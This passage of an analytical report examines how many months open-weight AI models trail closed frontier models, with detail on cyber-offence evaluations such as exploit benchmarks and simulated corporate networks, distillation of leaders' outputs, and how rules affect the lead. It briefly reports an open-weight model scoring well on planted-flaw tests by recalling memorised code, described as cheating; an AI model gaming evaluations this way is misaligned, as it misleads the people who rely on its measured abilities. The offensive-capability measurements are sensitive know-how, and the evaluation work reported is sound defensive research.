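A lead of nine months rather than five could make a large difference to defenders. Suppose they lose three months before they can start work, as in the earlier example without a rule. They then have six months left with the longer lead and two with the shorter one. If they finish half of the remaining work every two months, they complete about 88% of the total in six months and 50% in two.

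The factor of two is approximate. The analysts had to discard thresholds that an untested model would probably have reached first. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements about which to discard, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to include more data. The public scores also vary in quality. About 70% of those for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, come from developers' own reports.

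The private benchmarks have weaknesses too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Testers send the ARC-AGI puzzles to developers' commercial services, where they could leak. Either kind of access could raise closed models' scores and make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, is less open to this objection because its owners run every model themselves under the same conditions. Its owners also produced the LessWrong analysis.

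### Other biases and their direction

Private benchmarks don't fully remove the effect of training toward tests, because developers also train on the general types of task that appear in them. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag on real work is probably longer still, because large closed developers have more business customers and therefore get more feedback from actual use.

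Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, gives a commercial reason for the bias. The leading Chinese developers of open models want their models to appear close behind the best closed ones, so he presumes they focus slightly more on benchmarks. He thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this, because the models are strong. They are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, he notes, but do unexpectedly well on many other tests. In newer areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, he finds very little evidence either way.

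Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows that good benchmark scores can be misleading. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Cloutier and colleagues found it ahead of Fable 5 on their combined score. Taken literally, that result would mean a lag of little more than a month, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

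Measured lags also start too late if leaders hold their models back. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and a leader's best model may have none. A released model may also have existed for months before release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming that training of Mythos, the model behind it, ended in mid-February 2026. If a follower matched Fable 5 four months after its release, the lead counted from the end of training would be nearly eight months.

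Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. Owners of private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service and instead rent the open-weight model from another company that promises not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes run the model with subtle faults that lower its score. *How far behind are open models?* notes that testers can compare several hosts but can't easily rule out small losses in performance. Luck can also exaggerate the lag, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored slightly higher than it would on a second attempt. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at an early lucky result.

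Leaving out a follower can also make the average lag look longer. Epoch AI's May 2026 data had no index score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model with the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's calculation. Including it could have reduced the four-month average, but only slightly, because it came out on 24 April, five weeks before the period ended.

On balance, the published averages are probably too short. Using private instead of public benchmarks nearly doubles the lag, and the stricter definition of a match raises Epoch AI's figure by half. These corrections overlap, so multiplying them together would overcorrect. Other errors make the averages too long, but none of these studies estimates their size.

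### Sudden changes and unfinished lags

An average lag also hides sudden changes. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in late December 2024. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek R1 crossed some of o1-preview's thresholds with a lag of 4.3 months. Defenders who had planned on 9.8 months would have had less than half that time to prepare for the abilities R1 matched.

Leaders' releases also cause jumps in the measured lag. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the third. At the first era's pace, a follower that scores one point below the newest leading model can appear seven months further behind than one that matches it.

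These jumps may help explain why the studies disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that the gap peaked a month earlier and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The first study counts many thresholds on many benchmarks, including low thresholds that a follower crosses late, while the second counts only the best overall score on release day. Training toward public benchmarks can't fully explain the difference, because the LessWrong study finds the same growth on public and private tests.

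Some lags have not ended, and leaving them out makes followers look faster than they are. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of WeirdML results from 2025, found that after 11 months no open-weight model had matched the advance made by OpenAI's o1-preview. Three comparisons therefore put the lag behind o1-preview at 4.3 months on certain thresholds, 8.5 months on a combined score, and more than 11 months on unusual programming tasks.

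Suppose leaders have reached five levels of ability. Followers matched three of them after 3, 4 and 5 months, and the other two remain unmatched after 8 and 11 months. The three finished lags average 4 months. Including the two unfinished lags at their current lengths raises the average to 6.2 months, and the true average must be higher because neither has ended.

The 2026 LessWrong study partly deals with this by dating each lag to the follower's release. It can then compare lags that followers closed in 2026 with those they closed in 2024, without guessing how long the unfinished ones will last. But these lags are for older abilities, so they offer only a rough guide to a hospital that learns today of a leader's new ability and needs to know when followers will match it.

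### Months and points can move in opposite directions

A follower can fall further behind in points while catching up in months. The lag is roughly the gap in points divided by the speed at which leaders improve:

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Leaders improved more slowly before reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates 6 points a year for models without reasoning, against 14 for the frontier since September 2024. A larger gap in points can therefore be a shorter lag in time. A gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months at 14 points a year, while a gap of 6 points corresponds to 12 months at 6 points a year.

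The opposite can happen when leaders slow down. If their progress fell from 14 points a year to 6 and followers narrowed the gap from 8 points to 6, the lag would eventually rise from about seven months to 12. A sudden advance by a leader widens the gap in points on the day of release but doesn't change the measured lag that day, because the best follower still matches the same older model.

The lag in months is the right measure for deciding how long people have to install a patch or train staff. The gap in index points matters more if defenders hope to use the leader's model against attackers who have a follower's, because their advantage then depends on how much better the leader's model is. A general index may be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill, so followers' lags in cyber capability need to be measured separately.

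In the table, "too short" means that the true lag is probably longer than the measured one.

| Measure | Period | Lag | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B against GPT-4, reported by TIME | March 2023 to July 2024 | About 16 months | A single pair, which may not be typical |
| Capabilities index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Training toward public tests: too short |
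| Capabilities index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 with a strict match | Generous definition of a match: too short |
| GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4, yaroslavvb | March to June 2026 | 3.4 months | Best score on release day only: too short |
| Combined score for the third era, Cloutier and colleagues | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8 or 6 months | Choice of leader: either direction |
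| Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Training toward public tests: too short |
| Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | Poor hosting and leaders' access to some questions: too long |
| WeirdML, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | September 2024 to August 2025 | More than 11 months | Unfinished lag: too short |
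| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months | One small test: either direction |
| Models on a single gaming chip, Epoch AI | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Small models tuned to benchmarks: too short |

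## How far behind followers have been in cyber capability

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Researchers have measured this lag better than the lag in any other dangerous capability, partly because hacking is easy to score and safe to test. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and testers can build a network for a model to attack. But the lag differs a good deal between finding a flaw, turning it into an exploit and completing an attack.

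### AISI's tasks and its simulated network

In July 2026, AISI published its first public study of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of which may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released, and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), figuring out how a compiled program works, and cryptography. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Another 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

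At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

For the second test, AISI used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled.

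DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of cyber capability even when new. DeepSeek's model therefore lagged the frontier by at least seven months on the network, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, though the others gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it is bad at planning and keeping track of a long task.

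AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in similar internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Followers therefore seem to have narrowed the gap by two or three months within a year.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

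These prices matter because AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, whereas an attacker has a budget. On the narrow tasks, one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 45 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Suppose a cheap model succeeds at some harder task only once in 20 tries. If the tries are independent, 45 of them give it a 90% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

The lag may be shorter than the one AISI measured if the attacker can retry unnoticed. Retrying helps less against a company that monitors its network, because each failed attempt may raise an alarm.

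AISI's test networks have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the results are weak evidence of how any of these models would do against a well-defended company. The missing defences made the test easier for both open and closed models, so their effect on the lag is less clear. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

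### Three more estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, found a similar lag with different tests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and combined the results of several cyber benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The model was further behind in overall capability, where it was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

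Lyptus Research, a group that studies AI and hacking, measured time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Lyptus used 291 tasks and had ten security professionals help estimate how long each would take. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, that figure is for GLM-5, and the best closed models had a time horizon of 3.2 hours.

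By coincidence, Lyptus also found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two numbers together show how much less the follower could do:

follower's horizon ÷ leader's horizon = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of one doubling time, the follower's horizon is half the leader's, or about 1.6 hours. A larger token budget can make more difference than this lag. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at that doubling time. If followers' models benefit as much from extra tokens, an attacker using an open-weight model with a large token budget could attempt longer tasks than someone using the leader's model with a small one.

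In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the August successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the best closed models. It used the Cyber ECI, a version of its capabilities index limited to cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the June version of the index, which drew on about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them tested building exploits, and only one focused on defence. Some scores came from the developers. Others came from AISI's own tasks and networks, so the index is not an entirely independent check on AISI.

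| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks, AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network, AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 7 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Time horizon, Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber ECI, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

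Epoch AI and AISI used different mixtures of tests, so the longer lag for GLM-5.3 doesn't mean that followers lost ground over the summer. The measured lag in hacking depends on which parts of an attack the testers include.

### Why the stages of an attack have different lags

Finding a flaw is the stage best suited to weaker models. Many copies of a model can search different parts of a program at once, and a miss does little harm. Someone can then check the few promising results.

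An average score on building exploits can make a follower look close to the frontier when it still can't do what an attacker most wants. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to making the browser run any code the attacker chooses. In the July evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the top stage for any of the flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average.

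A long attack is harder still because each step is another chance to fail. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing all 32 steps is p^32. At 98% per step the chance is about 52%, and at 95% it is about 19%. Real models can sometimes recover, so this calculation exaggerates the gap, but a model can still be nearly as good as another on single tasks and much worse on a whole network.

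On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole network once in ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in six attempts out of ten. Mythos Preview reached its first outside users on 7 April, and Kimi K3 came out 100 days later. If one complete attack counts as catching up, Kimi K3 was little more than three months behind, but it had not matched Mythos Preview's reliability. A single success in ten attempts is weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

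UK AISI and CAISI call the evaluation preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. They switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were active but didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

Later tests also suggest a longer lag for long attacks. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

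In November 2026 the testing company Vals reported tests of AI models on two simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, met about 81%. The gap was wider on the more complex network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another. DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives there, and OpenAI's met 27. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays the results from WIRED, puts the cost per attempt at $2 to $3 for DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 for OpenAI's. Converting the gap in scores into months would require knowing when an earlier closed model would have reached 73%.

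The lag that matters to a defender depends on the attacker's skill. A criminal who can write exploits himself needs only a model that finds flaws, so his wait is short, while a novice who wants the model to do everything has to wait until it can manage the hardest stage of an attack.

### Had small open models already caught up?

Some security companies questioned whether Mythos Preview had any lead in finding flaws. In April 2026 the start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the new model. Vidoc published its own replication that month. If small open models could do the same work, defenders had no lead on this ability.

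The main reply is that AISLE showed the models the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to find it first, which is harder than recognising a vulnerability in code that has already been picked out.

For example, suppose a large program has 100,000 functions (short, separate pieces of code), ten of which contain a serious flaw. A small model recognises nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound functions. If it reads the whole program, it produces nine real findings and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred is real. If a better model recognises the same nine flaws but raises false alarms on only 0.01% of the sound functions, nearly half of its 19 or so reports are real. Testing both models on only the ten flawed functions would make them look equally good.

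Companies that used Mythos Preview noted how few false positives it produced. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. An advantage in building exploits therefore also helps with finding flaws.

AISLE's claim is still somewhat persuasive, since a cheap model can read every function in turn and many people can search at the same time. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, who work at the security company Hacktron, ran a test closer to real searching in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, because the models had to look for the flaws themselves. They gave eight models the same supporting software and no internet access, and asked each to search a small web application called Fider. They scored the models against 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had fixed after the models' stated training cutoffs. The open-weight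 models scored slightly below the best closed ones. The evidence is limited to one small application and comes from a company that sells such searches.

Evidence from the companies that used Mythos Preview is mixed. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

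Memory can also make a model look better at finding flaws than it is. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, but it wouldn't have that advantage with a company's private software. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory doesn't necessarily favour the followers.

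Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits but that its lead in finding flaws was uncertain. That seems right, so AISLE's challenge matters only for the flaw-finding part of an attack. A defender should assume that attackers can already find many flaws with open-weight models, while the harder exploits may still be some months away.

### How one jump can lengthen a lead

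Followers took four to seven months to match models released up to February 2026. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead, and AISI warned that its results couldn't predict how long followers would take to match it.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If the trend continued, an ordinary leading model would match Mythos Preview seven months after its release. Followers who stayed six months behind that trend would need another six:

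expected lead = months ahead of trend + usual lag = 7 + 6 = 13 months

The interval for the jump alone gives a range of 9 to 19 months. By this reasoning, followers would have matched Mythos Preview around May 2027, and defenders would have had about twice the usual time.

The calculation assumes that leaders made a jump and followers kept to their old pace. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security. If followers soon get the methods that produced the jump, they can jump too, and the extra seven months shrink or disappear.

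On one test, the gap between Mythos Preview and a follower largely disappeared. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview reached its first outside users. Anthropic then ran both models on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In July, Kimi K3 had built none on the same benchmark.

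Other results are less dramatic. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at only 4% of the 100 tasks in Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark, though GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives Zhipu AI's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench but ahead of both on CyberGym, which mostly measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description. The CyberGym result is weak evidence about the lag, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models were already close to the maximum possible score by June.

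Scores on the same benchmark can also vary widely between testers. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or about 14%, whereas UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable models reached the top stage for about half of the flaws. Setup or counting probably explains much of this difference. GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview is therefore meaningful within Anthropic's test, but another setup might have shown a larger gap between them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but a company trying to flatter its own model would be unlikely to report a near-tie.

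Someone who in April had planned on a 13-month lead would have had a lead of about four months on the exploits that GLM-5.3 could build. A jump in capability may lengthen the lead, but defenders can't safely count on the extra time until they know whether followers can match the jump.

### No comparable measurement for biology

There appears to be no comparable measurement of the lag in biology. The closest is a rougher estimate from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the frontier on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. "A few months" is too vague to compare with AISI's figures or to use in planning a vaccine programme.

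CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions to test its safeguards. It measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, which shows that its safeguards were weaker but not that it knew as much biology.

The lag in biological capability is also harder to measure. A computer can confirm within seconds that an exploit works, but testing whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen could take months of laboratory work, and much of it would be too dangerous to do. The lag in cyber capability can't be used to estimate the biological one, because AISI says its results support no inference about other capabilities.

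## What sets the lag, and what rules on leaders do to it

Followers catch up partly because training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. They can also use the leader's work by copying its published methods, hiring its staff, training on its models' answers or stealing its weights. Rules on leaders have little effect on how fast costs fall, but they can change how much of the leader's work reaches followers and how fast the leader advances.

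### Falling costs

To illustrate falling costs, Pilz and colleagues describe a capability X that nobody can afford at first. As efficiency improves, the largest spenders can afford it, then companies with moderate budgets, then individuals (the access effect). By then the largest spenders have capabilities well beyond X (the performance effect).

How long a follower waits depends on how fast costs fall and how much less it can spend. Suppose that X takes the leader's whole budget, B, on the day the leader reaches it, and that the cost then falls by a factor of k each year. A follower with a budget of B/r can afford X after t years, when

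B ÷ k^t = B ÷ r

which gives

lag = t = ln r ÷ ln k

Estimates of k range from about 3 to 60. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, takes the standard figure from a study of models up to 2023. That study found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI got 16 or 60, depending on how it averaged the results. It looked at models that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model.

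These figures are for training compute. Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and a follower may increase its spending. If its training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the lag becomes

lag = ln r ÷ (ln k + ln g)

The table shows the lag in months for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute (r = 10). The last column uses a growth rate of about fivefold a year, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the models that use the most compute.

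| Yearly efficiency gain (k) | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's spending stays the same (g = 1.4) | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 9 months | 6 months |

The true range is wider still. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that k is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. With constant compute, that interval alone allows a lag of anywhere from 7 months to more than three years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives some support for the low end of the range for k. It estimates that the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper chips.

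Followers have caught up faster than most of these numbers imply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took just under 10^25 FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26, so r is around 10 or more. A lag of five months would then need a k of about 50, even if the follower's compute grew fivefold a year. Efficiency may be improving very fast, or followers may be getting help from elsewhere. Or r may be smaller than this, because the model a follower matches need not have come from the leader's largest run.

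The formula also ignores differences in efficiency between models of the same age and size. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even after allowing for release date and developer, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With k = 6, a factor of 41 equals about two years of progress. A follower with an unusually efficient model can therefore catch up long before the average follower.

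### Training on a leader's outputs

Epoch AI suspects that most of the efficiency gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, and some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Even if distillation cut a follower's compute by only two-thirds, its lag in the k = 6 row would fall from 15 months to 8.

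A student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small open-weight model on mathematics problems. The model solved 3% of the school-level problems in GSM8K after training on only questions and answers, and 52 to 55% after training on the reasoning of three commercial models. On MATH, a harder set, reasoning raised the score only slightly, from 11% to between 12 and 16%. A very small model may be unable to absorb harder material, so the MATH result is weak evidence of what a large follower could gain.

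Leading developers say followers do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked the campaign's core to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

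The Information, a technology news site, later reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (relayed in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). Its sources were anonymous, and nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm or refute the report. Even if the report is true, it doesn't show how many months the two companies saved.

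The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers indirect evidence that a leader's filters can slow followers. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of that skill. A simpler explanation, which fits the results equally well, is that exploits are hard to build. The filters also don't explain why GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on the same exploit benchmark a month later, although Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. A follower can evidently learn to build exploits without many of the leader's examples.

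Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. But The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* explains that the technique can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. Its main use is to transfer selected skills to smaller, cheaper models, and transferring one skill may be enough to spread a dangerous capability.

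### Published methods, staff and stolen weights

Methods that spread through the whole field save followers much of the compute they would otherwise need. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Among major developers, the compute needed for one particular low score fell by a factor of 50, and shared methods contributed about as much to that fall as each company's own methods. At the frontier, though, 80 to 90% of performance came from the amount of compute.

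Their estimate doesn't separate published papers from other ways methods spread. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. They think efficiency gains now spread mainly when employees change companies, and otherwise through leaks or when two teams have the same idea. They don't estimate how many months a new employee saves a follower.

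Knowing a method doesn't guarantee its full benefit, because some methods help only with a lot of compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate these from methods that help at any scale. In their tests on small models, the methods that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. They credit the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a factor of 20 to 50, but only for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a similar pattern. Ten years of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 at 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole.

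This slows hobbyists much more than it slows DeepSeek, which trains models at a scale where the best methods work. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million processor-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performs similarly or worse, took 30.8 million on better chips.

Stolen weights would remove the lag altogether. Theft is a serious possibility, but the accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek described above concern outputs, not weights, so theft has no known effect on the lags measured so far. A government that stole a model might keep it to itself, and criminals would then still have to wait.

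### Do small budgets converge on the frontier?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect falling costs to let "meek" models, trained on small fixed budgets, perform almost as well as the best models of the day, rather than only matching older ones.

They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, and L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. With their α of 0.155, ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss. They assume that chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, so a meek model's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. Both models' losses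 approach L₀, and the gap between them first widens and then closes. With these numbers, it is widest a little over three years after the two start with equal budgets.

This convergence in performance doesn't shorten the lag in time. Under the same assumptions, a meek model takes ln 14 ÷ ln 3.9 ≈ 1.9 times as long as the leader to reach any given level. It needs nearly ten years to reach the leader's five-year level and more than nineteen to reach the leader's ten-year level. The lag therefore grows from under five years to more than nine while the difference in loss shrinks towards zero.

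The claim therefore gives no reason to expect shorter leads on fixed capabilities, though defenders who rely on having the better model would lose some of their advantage. The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run were closing in on the best ones, but the gap looked constant or growing when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute.

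*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that the result depends on how performance is measured. Models with small budgets always converge on the leaders eventually if the measure has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, but they may not if it has none. In chess, for example, a program on a cheap phone can now beat any human player, but it still loses to a stronger program.

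Some dangerous capabilities are fixed tasks, such as helping a novice through a particular laboratory procedure. Once a model does this reliably, further improvement adds little danger. Others have no obvious ceiling, such as how many companies an attacker can break into at once or how quickly he adapts to their defences. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's compute only delays capabilities of the first kind but may leave a lasting gap in the second. They also warn that a gap can widen for a long time before it closes.

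### Rules that keep the leader's work in

A rule can lengthen the lag by making the leader harder to copy. Requiring good security for model weights protects the whole lead, and limits on distillation protect part of it. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99%, but this figure measures volume, and a follower may need only a small amount of the right data.

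The Chinese developers then reportedly turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, one company's caution did little for the field as a whole. That is a good argument for a rule covering every leading developer, since distillers could not then switch to a leader with looser defences. The rule would work less well against a follower that could distil another follower's model.

Staged release delays distillation because a follower can't collect outputs at scale while only vetted defenders have access. If a follower needs four months of work after the public release, each month of managed access adds a month to the lead. Staged release doesn't delay a follower that builds the capability independently.

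### Slowing the leader

A rule that slows the leader's development shortens the lead, but it also delays the capability itself. Suppose a leader would reach some capability in month 0 and an independent follower would reach it in month 6. If the leader has to pause for three months first, it reaches the capability in month 3, and its lead falls from six months to three.

| | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Lead |
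|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Leader reaches it | | Follower reaches it | 6 months |
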